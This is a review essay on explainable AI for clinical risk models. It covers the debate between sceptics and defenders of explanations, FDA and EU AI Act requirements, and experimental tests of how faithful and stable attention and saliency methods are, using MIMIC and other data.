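*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) accepts explanations as a help in describing how a model behaves in general, but not as justification for a single prediction. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that users often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, so they rely on unsupported intuition. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) cites Ghassemi and colleagues for the related point that knowing a model's most important inputs does not show that the model uses them as a clinician would expect.

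Suppose a map for the invented patient highlights the systolic pressure of 82 at hour 20. A doctor will probably assume that the model has detected shock. But the model may have responded to the drop from 109, to the combination with a fast heart rate, or to staff taking a reading at all after a twelve-hour gap. The highlight is consistent with each of these, and the doctor assumes the one that makes medical sense.

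A developer who studies many patients can go further, because they can follow up a suspicious pattern with more tests. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model trained on MIMIC-III in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The predictions might be accurate at that hospital, but they would become unreliable if visiting habits changed. In another example, researchers found that models detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on features such as the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. Abgrall and colleagues give both cases as reasons to want explanations. Both also fit the sceptics' distinction, since the researchers were auditing a model, not deciding how to treat a patient.

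### A simple account of a complicated function

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object that many explanations come from a second algorithm, which fits a simple function to the black box's outputs without using the patients' actual outcomes. The hospital still acts on the black box's prediction. The simple function cannot match the black box everywhere, since the two would then be the same function.

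In the earlier example, KernelSHAP attributed half of the score to lactate and half to blood pressure. A clinician who mistook this for the model's rule would expect the score to halve if blood pressure were normal, but it would fall to 0.

Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They add several further objections:

- Explanations can be unstable, in ways that even experts may be unable to account for.
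- After a mistake, an approximate explanation may confuse the search for its source, especially when a product combines several black boxes.
- People weave explanations into stories that fit their prior beliefs, and become overconfident.
- If regulators allow only models that a simple function can approximate, developers may have to give up accuracy.

Their description fits KernelSHAP, which uses a second model, better than it fits occlusion or RETAIN. Occlusion reports the model's actual output for an altered record, and RETAIN's contributions are terms in its own calculation. The scores from these two methods therefore give real information about the model, although a short list of them leaves out most of what a network does with hundreds of inputs.

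Babic and colleagues themselves suggest letting users request the model's output for altered inputs, which is close to occlusion. They also accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses to test. For decisions where fairness matters, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would prefer a readable model even if it were less accurate.

### What medicine accepts without an explanation

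A broader sceptical argument starts from how medicine evaluates drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence of benefit justified the use of both drugs.

Convincing explanations have also supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took supplements of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. Sceptics conclude that careful testing is a better reason to use an opaque tool than a plausible account of how it works.

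Babic and colleagues add that many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug and rely on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have examined them. Abgrall and colleagues argue that demanding a full explanation only from software may be a double standard, because an intensive care doctor's decision to admit a patient often involves intuition or hidden bias.

On this view, the pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective gave a correct prediction of risk under usual care. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. It would be dangerous to use that prediction to decide who needs intensive care, because that is a question about cause. Sceptics would therefore restrict each model to the decision it has been tested for. However, doctors noticed the danger by reading the model, so the case also supports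 those who want models that people can inspect.

### The reply from defenders of explanation

Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explainable AI. One is that explanations fail for single patients. They reply that this applies mostly to images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself and nobody can tell whether the model identifies a kidney where a doctor does. Entries in a health record have clear meanings, so if a method highlights body mass index and glucose, a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible. Clinicians can also weigh an explanation against other information, as they already do when a scan and a blood test conflict.

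This reply answers part of the objection. A label such as "systolic pressure, hour 20" shows which input the method highlighted, but not whether the model responded to its level, its change or its presence. Some entries in a record are also hard to interpret, as Mincu and colleagues found when a warming blanket came top of their ranking. Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians could report odd explanations, which would help find faults in the model as a whole. Ghassemi and colleagues already accept this use of explanations.

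Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials as the proper test of a medical tool. They write that explanation techniques are generally not sources of evidence on causal effects, and that a description of a model has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. Defenders and sceptics thus agree that explanations generally do not provide causal evidence, which is the point that matters most for reading attributions as medical findings.

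They disagree about what explanations add. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers need not choose between testing a model and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and frequently fail, so developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. But the history of mastectomy suggests that plausibility can be a poor guide. Developers might discard a model that had learned the true death rates of patients with asthma, because it would look implausible.

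Their case is stronger when conditions change after a trial. The model that relied on priests' visits could succeed in a trial and still fail at a hospital with different customs. An explanation might reveal that weakness in advance. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) that opacity is a problem partly because it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work elsewhere, but Grote's preferred solution is a model that is interpretable by design.

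Cinà and colleagues reply to the claim that medicine should not give up accuracy for explanations by arguing that simple models can often match complex ones. Their example is about predicting reoffending, not medicine, but Abgrall and colleagues also report that the difference in accuracy is often minimal on structured medical data. Even Babic and colleagues concede that complex models may have little advantage on such data, and they expect simple models to lose the most accuracy on images and genetic sequences. Researchers have to compare simple and complex models on the same long hospital records to find out whether those records are more like simple tables or images in this respect.

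Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They note that some medical tools require more understanding than others, since only specialists may operate X-ray machines, and that not knowing how a treatment works is a problem to solve. This is a fair argument for training users and continuing research, but it does not show that an attribution for one patient gives a clinician the kind of understanding a radiographer has.

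Their replies to the other four criticisms are shorter and concede more.

| Criticism | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations can be wrong, or someone can manipulate them | Every technology can fail, and users can learn how to respond | A clinician may have no way to notice a failure in one patient |
| Users favour explanations that confirm their beliefs | Researchers also misuse p-values, and the remedy is training and better design | Whether training works for these tools |
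| Nobody has an objective measure of a good explanation | Researchers should run more experiments and build benchmarks | The criticism stands for now |
| Explanations may be dangerous for untrained users | Different users need different explanations | Whether to show them at the bedside at all |

### The argument from intensive care

Abgrall and colleagues argue both sides for intensive care, where decisions are urgent. They cite a survey in which 71% of intensive care staff were unsure or disagreed that AI could be used reliably in their decisions. Doctors may hesitate to act on a score they cannot understand, and a decision based on one is hard to take responsibility for or discuss with a family. Abgrall and colleagues also value explanations that let doctors focus on "modifiable factors" in conditions such as sepsis and kidney injury.

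That last argument goes from a claim about the model to a claim about cause. Sceptics fear that readers will make the same inference and treat a factor because the model used it.

Abgrall and colleagues argue that a model that consistently outperforms clinicians could be ethically justifiable without an explanation, though they would want clinicians to be able to check its decisions independently. Their example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, commercial software that forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. It has no straightforward physiological explanation, but they credit it with preventing low blood pressure during surgery and cite a randomised trial. They also note that an explanation may make users less able to spot a model's major errors, a risk that experiments with clinicians can measure.

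They conclude that explainability is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for trust. Their checklist for clinicians covers the model's main variables as well as its data source, known weaknesses and tests in real clinical settings. This meets the sceptics' demand for validation while keeping explanations. It does not settle what a doctor should do when a well-validated model gives a strange explanation for a particular patient.

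### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A new drug usually has to pass randomized trials, but Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on past records, as did Rajkomar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues with their own models. Such tests measure how well a model ranks patients whom staff treated without seeing its scores, but not what happens when staff see the scores, ignore some alerts and treat other patients earlier.

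A model's success on past records is therefore more like a promising early result for a drug than a successful trial. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development are never approved, and about half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there. These rates may not apply to software, but they show why promising early results are not enough in medicine.

In 2021, Babic and colleagues reported that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices through a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a product already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. They want regulators to put more emphasis on well-designed trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. Without such trials, the comparison with aspirin does not justify relying on an opaque model.

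A model is also less constant than a drug. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on which tests staff order and how they record them. A model's trial result may therefore not hold at another hospital, or at the same one after its routines change.

Evidence that aspirin relieved pain did not show how it worked. Similarly, a trial that found fewer deaths on wards with a sepsis alarm would support using the alarm, but it would not show that the alarm's attributions were faithful, or that raising the invented patient's blood pressure at hour 20 would have helped.

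### What the law asks for

US law does not require every clinical model to come with an explanation. It exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, and one of the four conditions is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance whose current version is dated 29 January 2026.

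Under this guidance, many of the models discussed so far would be devices however good their explanations were. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, and software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. The FDA considers that when a decision is urgent, clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more likely to over-rely on automated advice.

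An explanation could matter more for a model like RETAIN, which predicts heart failure over months. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from inputs such as blood pressure and smoking, if the software meets the other conditions. If the same software predicted an event within 24 hours, the FDA would treat it as a device.

An attribution map would supply only part of what the FDA recommends for independent review. The FDA also recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe the development data and the general method in plain language, report the results of validation studies, and tell the user about missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. For the invented patient, this last recommendation would mean telling the user that the pH used at hour 20 was measured at hour 1.

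One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the review condition because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show which key variables influenced the recommendation. A map could fix only the last of these faults. The FDA's recommendations on this condition mention usability testing but include no test of faithfulness, so a plausible map could appear to fix that fault even if it misdescribed the model.

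The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to have human oversight and be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Abgrall and colleagues note that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and relies on documentation and information for users instead of requiring explanation tools. The Act therefore does not require an attribution map, and a map alone would not be enough, because users also need to know how accurate the system is and where it fails.

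The Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A map of one risk score would not be enough, because it does not show how the hospital used the score.

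The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Under this regulation, the requirements will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

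### Where the four views part

The most basic disagreement is whether an explanation describes the model. Supporters of attention, saliency methods and clinical concepts each think their own kind of explanation can, while sceptics doubt that any short summary can be faithful enough to act on. Experiments that remove or change inputs provide evidence on this question.

The views also differ on how stable explanations should be. Babic and colleagues expect similar patients to get similar explanations, whereas someone auditing a model may tolerate more variation if the general pattern holds. Cinà and colleagues, like supporters of concepts, expect a good explanation to help clinicians catch errors, while sceptics expect it to make them overconfident.

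Even if an explanation is faithful, stable and useful, researchers still have to show whether it is true of patients. Cinà and colleagues, like the sceptics, deny that it is generally evidence of cause. It can establish an association or only suggest one to test, depending on what else researchers do with the patients' data.

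## Do explanations describe what the model does?

Researchers test whether an explanation describes what the model does by changing the attention weights, the inputs or the model itself, then checking whether the prediction and the explanation respond as they should. Much of the early work concerned attention.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that, across a range of language tasks, attention weights often had no correlation with gradients and very different weights could give the same prediction. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) then repeated the tests on hospital notes in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. They used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts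 General Hospital to predict complications after hip surgery and after knee surgery.

Attention made the LSTMs better predictors on all five tasks. For death within a year, it raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83, although logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82. To find out whether the weights also explained the predictions, the researchers ranked the words in each patient's notes by attention weight and by gradient. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ:

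τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the LSTMs, the average τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, depending on the task and the outcome. The two rankings therefore ordered roughly 62% to 75% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ was between 0.55 and 0.89. The difference fits the earlier account of mixing, because each hidden state in the simpler network contains only its own word. But low agreement does not show which ranking is wrong, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are also hard to interpret.

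Their second test changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each patient's weights 100 times, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance. In most cases the prediction barely changed. In one example, a very different pattern of attention changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

For example, suppose the final layer would give three hidden states scores of 2, 1 and 0 if it received each one alone. Attention weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 produce an average score of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. Both sets give a risk of 73%, even though the second hidden state gets no weight in the first set and all of it in the other. Notes of several thousand words allow far more such substitutions.

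Jain and colleagues also replaced the learned attention weights with weights based on each word's score in a logistic regression. Without retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the 25 conditions, which was the largest loss. For knee complications, it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. They concluded that nobody should treat attention weights as explanations of predictions from clinical notes.

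Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to the first of the two papers. They accepted its comparison with gradients but objected to its altered weights. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights invented separately for each patient do not come from any model that could exist. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

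"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) reports several experiments on LSTMs, including two tasks based on MIMIC discharge summaries (detecting diabetes, and telling chronic from acute anaemia). The first experiment forced the model to give every word the same attention weight. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but hardly changed it on two sets of news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that if a model predicts equally well without learned attention, it is a poor test of whether attention weights explain predictions.

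They then trained an adversary, a complete second LSTM, to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ × KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD measures how far apart the two models' predictions ŷ are, and KL does the same for their attention weights α. A larger λ pushes the adversary's attention further from the original's. For diabetes, one adversary kept the original F1 of 0.775 with an average attention divergence of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. For anaemia, another reached an F1 of 0.942 with a divergence of 0.48. So real models with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that searching one patient at a time had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights could vary.

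Their last experiment tested whether the weights were useful to another model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and made it combine the words using fixed weights from one of several sources. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
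| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on diabetes and film reviews, though not on anaemia. The diabetes result is less clear because this adversary used a higher λ and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. The film review adversary still predicted as well as the original, so the simple network's poor performance with its weights is better evidence that the original weights captured something the adversary's did not.

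The two sides tested different claims. The model often made the same prediction after its attention weights were swapped, so a reader cannot say it made a prediction because it attended to certain words. But nobody removed any words from the notes, so the swap does not show that the highlighted words were unimportant. The experiment with the simple network shows that attention tends to fall on words that help predict the diagnosis. This is mainly a finding about the notes. The LSTM could still have relied on other words, because their content reached the same hidden states.

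Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversarial models should concern anyone who looks to attention weights for the one true account of a model. They still defend the weights as plausible explanations, and some clinical researchers have adopted this position. In *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020) built a model that predicts sepsis and death from intensive care notes, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.78, and displayed the sentences with the highest attention. They describe these sentences as plausible rationales that may not fully represent the model's behaviour, which is apt because the attention layer comes after a transformer that has already mixed information between sentences.

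### Tests with a known answer

Neither side in this dispute knew which words the LSTM had used. Other researchers created situations in which they knew at least part of the answer.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image model's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. If an explanation reflects what the model has learned, it should then change completely. In a second test, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels, so the models could memorise the training images but learn nothing that applied to new ones.

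Plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without any model or training.

Integrated Gradients maps of a bird still looked like the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the ranking of pixels by signed attribution lost all correlation with the original ranking almost at once. The method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the map can show the shape of the input even when the gradients are meaningless. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* later left out this multiplication and found that Integrated Gradients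 and DeepLIFT maps both changed when the weights were randomised.

The same thing could happen with patient records. If the baseline is the average patient, a very abnormal lactate value can get a large attribution from an untrained network because it is far from average, and a clinician would find that highlight convincing. Repeating the calculation with random weights checks for this problem and takes little compute. If the attributions change, the explanation depends on the model, but it may still be wrong.

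In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) designed a harder test for sequence models. They generated artificial records of random noise, each with 50 variables over 50 time steps. In certain cells they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only those cells could reveal the class. They made 70 datasets by varying the position of these cells and the type of noise, and trained LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks on them. They then applied ten saliency methods to the models with more than 95% accuracy.

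They measured precision (how much of what a method highlighted was informative) and recall (how much of the informative part it highlighted). The methods usually highlighted the right time steps but failed to identify which variables mattered within them. For the invented patient, such a map might correctly highlight hour 21 but mark the heart rate, blood pressure, pH and noradrenaline alike. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method, and for LSTMs the methods were often no better than random scores.

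To improve the maps, Ismail and colleagues scored time steps and variables separately. They masked each time step in turn and recorded how much the map changed, did the same for each variable, and multiplied the two results. With plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The gain on real records seems smaller. When Yeo and colleagues compared methods on MIMIC in 2026, this method scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all five of their models, but by only 0.003 to 0.013 on their main measure of faithfulness.

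Both sets of experiments are several years old, and neither gives an error rate for current clinical models. Ismail and colleagues generated each variable independently, whereas heart rate and blood pressure change together. Even on artificial data, a network may not need every informative cell, so the planted cells show where the information is but not exactly which parts the network used. The experiments do show that a saliency method can fail badly on an accurate model and still produce a convincing map.

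### Removing inputs and keeping only a few

Nobody can plant the answer in a real hospital record, so researchers usually fall back on removing the top-ranked inputs or keeping only those. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, set out two measures that clinical researchers now use widely:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top-ranked inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top-ranked inputs alone)

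Here f is the predicted probability of the class the model chose. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the highlighted inputs, and low sufficiency, because those inputs alone nearly reproduce the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value means the inputs are more sufficient.

Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.05 and adds 0.40 for low blood pressure, 0.20 for low pH and 0.05 for fever. A patient with all three has a risk of 0.70. One explanation ranks blood pressure and pH highest, and another ranks fever and pH highest.

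| Top two inputs | Risk without them | Comprehensiveness | Risk from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, pH | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Fever, pH | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first explanation is better on both measures. But its scores for the top two inputs would be the same if it had wrongly ranked pH above pressure. To account for order, researchers remove progressively more of the top-ranked inputs and average the scores. Removing pressure, then pH, then fever gives scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.65, an average of 0.55. Removing pH first lowers the average to 0.48. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

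The two measures can also disagree when inputs are redundant, like the noradrenaline order and the nurse's note of the infusion. Removing only the order doesn't change the prediction, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result for an influential input. Keeping the order without the note doesn't change the prediction either, so its sufficiency is 0, the best possible result.

Some models react more strongly than others to any missing input, so a score means little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also score random rankings. In one of their tasks, a model reads reports of randomised trials and decides what effect a treatment had. Attention agreed far better than chance with the passages that human readers had marked as evidence (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the passages that attention ranked highest made no difference to the prediction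 (comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random scores). The model performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429, so it may have made little use of the relevant text.

### The 2026 benchmark on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues applied these measures to hospital records on a larger scale. The three tasks were to predict death in a dataset of 137,778 patients, length of stay in one of 220,853 samples, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) in one of 179,945 samples. For each task they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

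They compared six methods against random scores on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task. The methods were gradient-weighted attention (the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, LIME and GIM. KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a linear formula to the model's outputs for altered records, but LIME weights those records by a rule of thumb. GIM changes how gradients pass through a transformer to account for later parts of the network compensating when an earlier part changes.

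Fan and colleagues ranked the methods by multiplying comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency). The two explanations in the example above would score 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Three models and three tasks made nine pairings, but gradient-weighted attention applies only to the six whose model has attention.

| Method | Pairings in which it beat random scores | Pairings in which it beat Integrated Gradients |
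|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The top three methods always beat random scores, so their explanations contain real information about these models. LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to random scores in three pairings, a serious failure for methods hospitals might use to check a model. DeepLIFT's losses were all on models with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that its layer-by-layer calculation does not suit attention layers, where other parts of the network can compensate for a change.

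The lead of gradient-weighted attention over Integrated Gradients is less certain. It is based on six pairings, and counting wins ignores the size of each win. Fan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients was close behind whenever it did not come first. They did not include raw attention weights among the six methods, so the result does not support those either.

The methods differed more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take about 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which was faster than LIME. They call KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for such tasks and recommend against both. That is fair for auditing a whole population, but KernelSHAP's 300 hours comes to about eight seconds per patient, which would rarely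 matter to a doctor who wants one explanation. KernelSHAP and LIME were also less faithful, which is the better reason to avoid them.

A faithful explanation can also describe a model that predicts badly. The three models for ketoacidosis had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.86 and accuracies above 99.5%, but the condition was so rare that a model could be almost as accurate by never predicting it. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged patients who have the condition over possible alarm thresholds, was only 0.08 to 0.11. On average, about nine in ten alarms would therefore be false, and a perfectly faithful map of an alarm would usually show what led the model to a wrong prediction.

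Predicting length of stay raises a similar problem. The transformer chose the right category for only 24% of samples, compared with 58% or 59% for the other two models. Gradient-weighted attention did not perform well for the transformer on this task, though it did for every other pairing of model and task. Fan and colleagues attribute the exception to the model being poorly trained.

### Deleted measurements and impossible patients

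Fan and colleagues do not specify what they put in place of the values they removed, and this choice can determine which method scores best. If a researcher deletes every blood pressure reading from the invented patient's record, the record describes someone who received noradrenaline for low blood pressure although nobody had measured it. The training data probably contain no such patient. If the predicted risk then jumps, the model may have relied on the blood pressure, or its output may be erratic because the record is unlike any it was trained on. Under comprehensiveness, the jump counts as evidence of faithfulness in either case. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because keeping only the top 5% of readings leaves a nearly empty record.

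*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how much a model's response to strange inputs can affect the score. It adds a step to a language model to detect texts that have been cut down for the test and change the output only for those, so the model handles complete texts as before. On the task about randomised trials, the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.13 to 0.61 while F1 stayed at 58.2%. Random highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, ending above attention. Clinical developers are unlikely to cheat like this, but an ordinary network could also treat records with large gaps differently from complete ones.

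One answer, called ROAR, is to retrain the model on records with the same inputs removed, so that such records are no longer unfamiliar to it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises this method and later work showing that the pattern of deleted inputs can itself reveal the class. The test on GARLIC also retrained a model and has the same weaknesses.

Another option is to replace each reading with a realistic value. Yeo and colleagues ran three tests, in which they deleted readings, replaced them with medians, or replaced them with the patient's own nearest values. Whether raw attention or Integrated Gradients scored higher often depended on which test they used. Each cell gives the average comprehensiveness for attention, then for Integrated Gradients.

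| Model | Deletion | Median | Nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | **0.191**, 0.112 | 0.085, **0.100** | 0.053, **0.060** |
| Pretrained transformer | **0.068**, 0.061 | 0.033, **0.086** | 0.019, **0.051** |
| HyMaTE | **0.143**, 0.066 | 0.082, **0.098** | **0.051**, 0.049 |
| STraTS | 0.038, **0.095** | 0.019, **0.106** | 0.016, **0.067** |

Attention does better than the other method on three of the four models when values are deleted, and on none when they are replaced with medians. When they are replaced with the nearest values, it does better on one model, but by less than the margin of error. The explanations are the same in every column, so a researcher could defend either method by choosing how to replace the values.

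Part of the reason may be that deletion also removes the record that staff took a measurement, whereas the other two replacements change only its value. Attention may be better at finding events whose presence affects the prediction, and Integrated Gradients at finding values that affect it. The median test probably also favours Integrated Gradients, because Yeo and colleagues used medians as the method's baseline, so both the test and the method compare a value with the median.

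The nearest value is the most realistic of the three replacements, but like Dynamask's averages over time, it can hide the model's reliance on a measurement that stays steady. Replacing the invented patient's systolic pressure of 82 at hour 20 with the 85 from hour 21 would hardly change the predicted risk, even if the model relied on low blood pressure more than on anything else.

A better replacement would be a value that the patient could plausibly have had, given the rest of the record. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that this requires an accurate model of how the inputs vary together, and rejects deletion tests as unreliable. Such a model is hard to build for intensive care records, because most values are missing and treatment changes the measurements. It would also need its own validation.

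Even with realistic replacements, a large change in the prediction shows only that the removed inputs mattered to the model as a group. The group can include many inputs that did not matter and miss others that did. Ismail and colleagues generated their own data, so they could replace each masked cell with a fresh value from exactly the right distribution. The saliency methods that caused the steepest drop in accuracy still usually had the lowest precision and recall for the planted cells.

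## Do explanations stay the same across retrained models, methods and time steps?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still depend on randomness in training. Neural networks start from random weights and usually receive the training data in a random order, so two training runs on the same records produce different models. Suppose both models predict equally well, but one attributes the invented patient's risk to low blood pressure and the other to low pH. Each explanation may be true of its own model, but the difference between them comes from training, not from the patient. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues for this reason that researchers should not treat structures inside a model trained on data about a disease as a definitive account of that disease.

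### How two equally good models can use different inputs

Clinical variables often carry the same information. Creatinine and urea, for example, both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose they always rise and fall together, so that on a standardised scale, where 0 is average, every patient has x₁ = x₂. A linear model computes the score

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose also that the model predicts best when the score equals this shared value. Then any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same predictions. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it changes these two by the same amount at every step. The difference between them therefore stays at its random starting value.

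| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (creatinine, urea) | 0.3, −0.1 | −0.2, 0.4 |
| Final weights | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Score for a patient with both values at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, average patient as baseline | 1.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 1.6 |

The main reason given is creatinine in run A and urea in run B. The two models have the same AUROC and both explanations are exact, so we can't use a faithfulness test to choose between them.

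Real variables are not perfectly correlated, so training has some chance to tell them apart. If two variables have a correlation of 0.95, a least-squares fit by gradient descent corrects errors in the sum of their weights 39 times faster than errors in the difference (1.95 divided by 0.05). Developers who stop training when accuracy stops improving may therefore keep much of the random difference between the weights. A network with hundreds of correlated inputs has many more ways to reach the same accuracy.

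Conditional Shapley values, which account for correlations in the data, would give creatinine and urea 1 each in both runs, because either value reveals the other. That explanation is stable because it describes how the two vary together in patients, but a reader could not tell from it which of them the model used.

### Retraining the same network

Retraining can change a model's predictions as well as its explanations. *Instability in clinical risk prediction models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) found that repeatedly training one model on the same outpatient records could give significantly different results for individual patients. Two models that disagree about a patient's risk will have different explanations for it, so a fair comparison of explanations needs equally accurate models and cases where their predictions agree. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations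 to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses this design for text. The researchers trained 200 versions of a language model, kept a set whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and compared explanations only for texts that every model in the set labelled the same way.

In the largest retraining experiment on clinical time series, Yadav and Subbian (2025, *When Attention Fails*) trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM with attention, each from a different random start, to predict death and classify patients by severity. For individual patients, the attention weights varied significantly between versions. Yadav and Subbian inspected the weight distributions by eye and found that the models did not consistently give high weight to the same variables at the same times. They conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions based on such data.

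A clinician who wants a reason that is about the patient should accept that conclusion. Yadav and Subbian also take the variation as a challenge to the faithfulness of attention, but it supports that inference less well, because explanations can differ and still be faithful. Runs A and B had different explanations because they relied on different inputs. Changing the inputs to each of the 1,000 LSTMs would show whether their explanations differ for the same reason.

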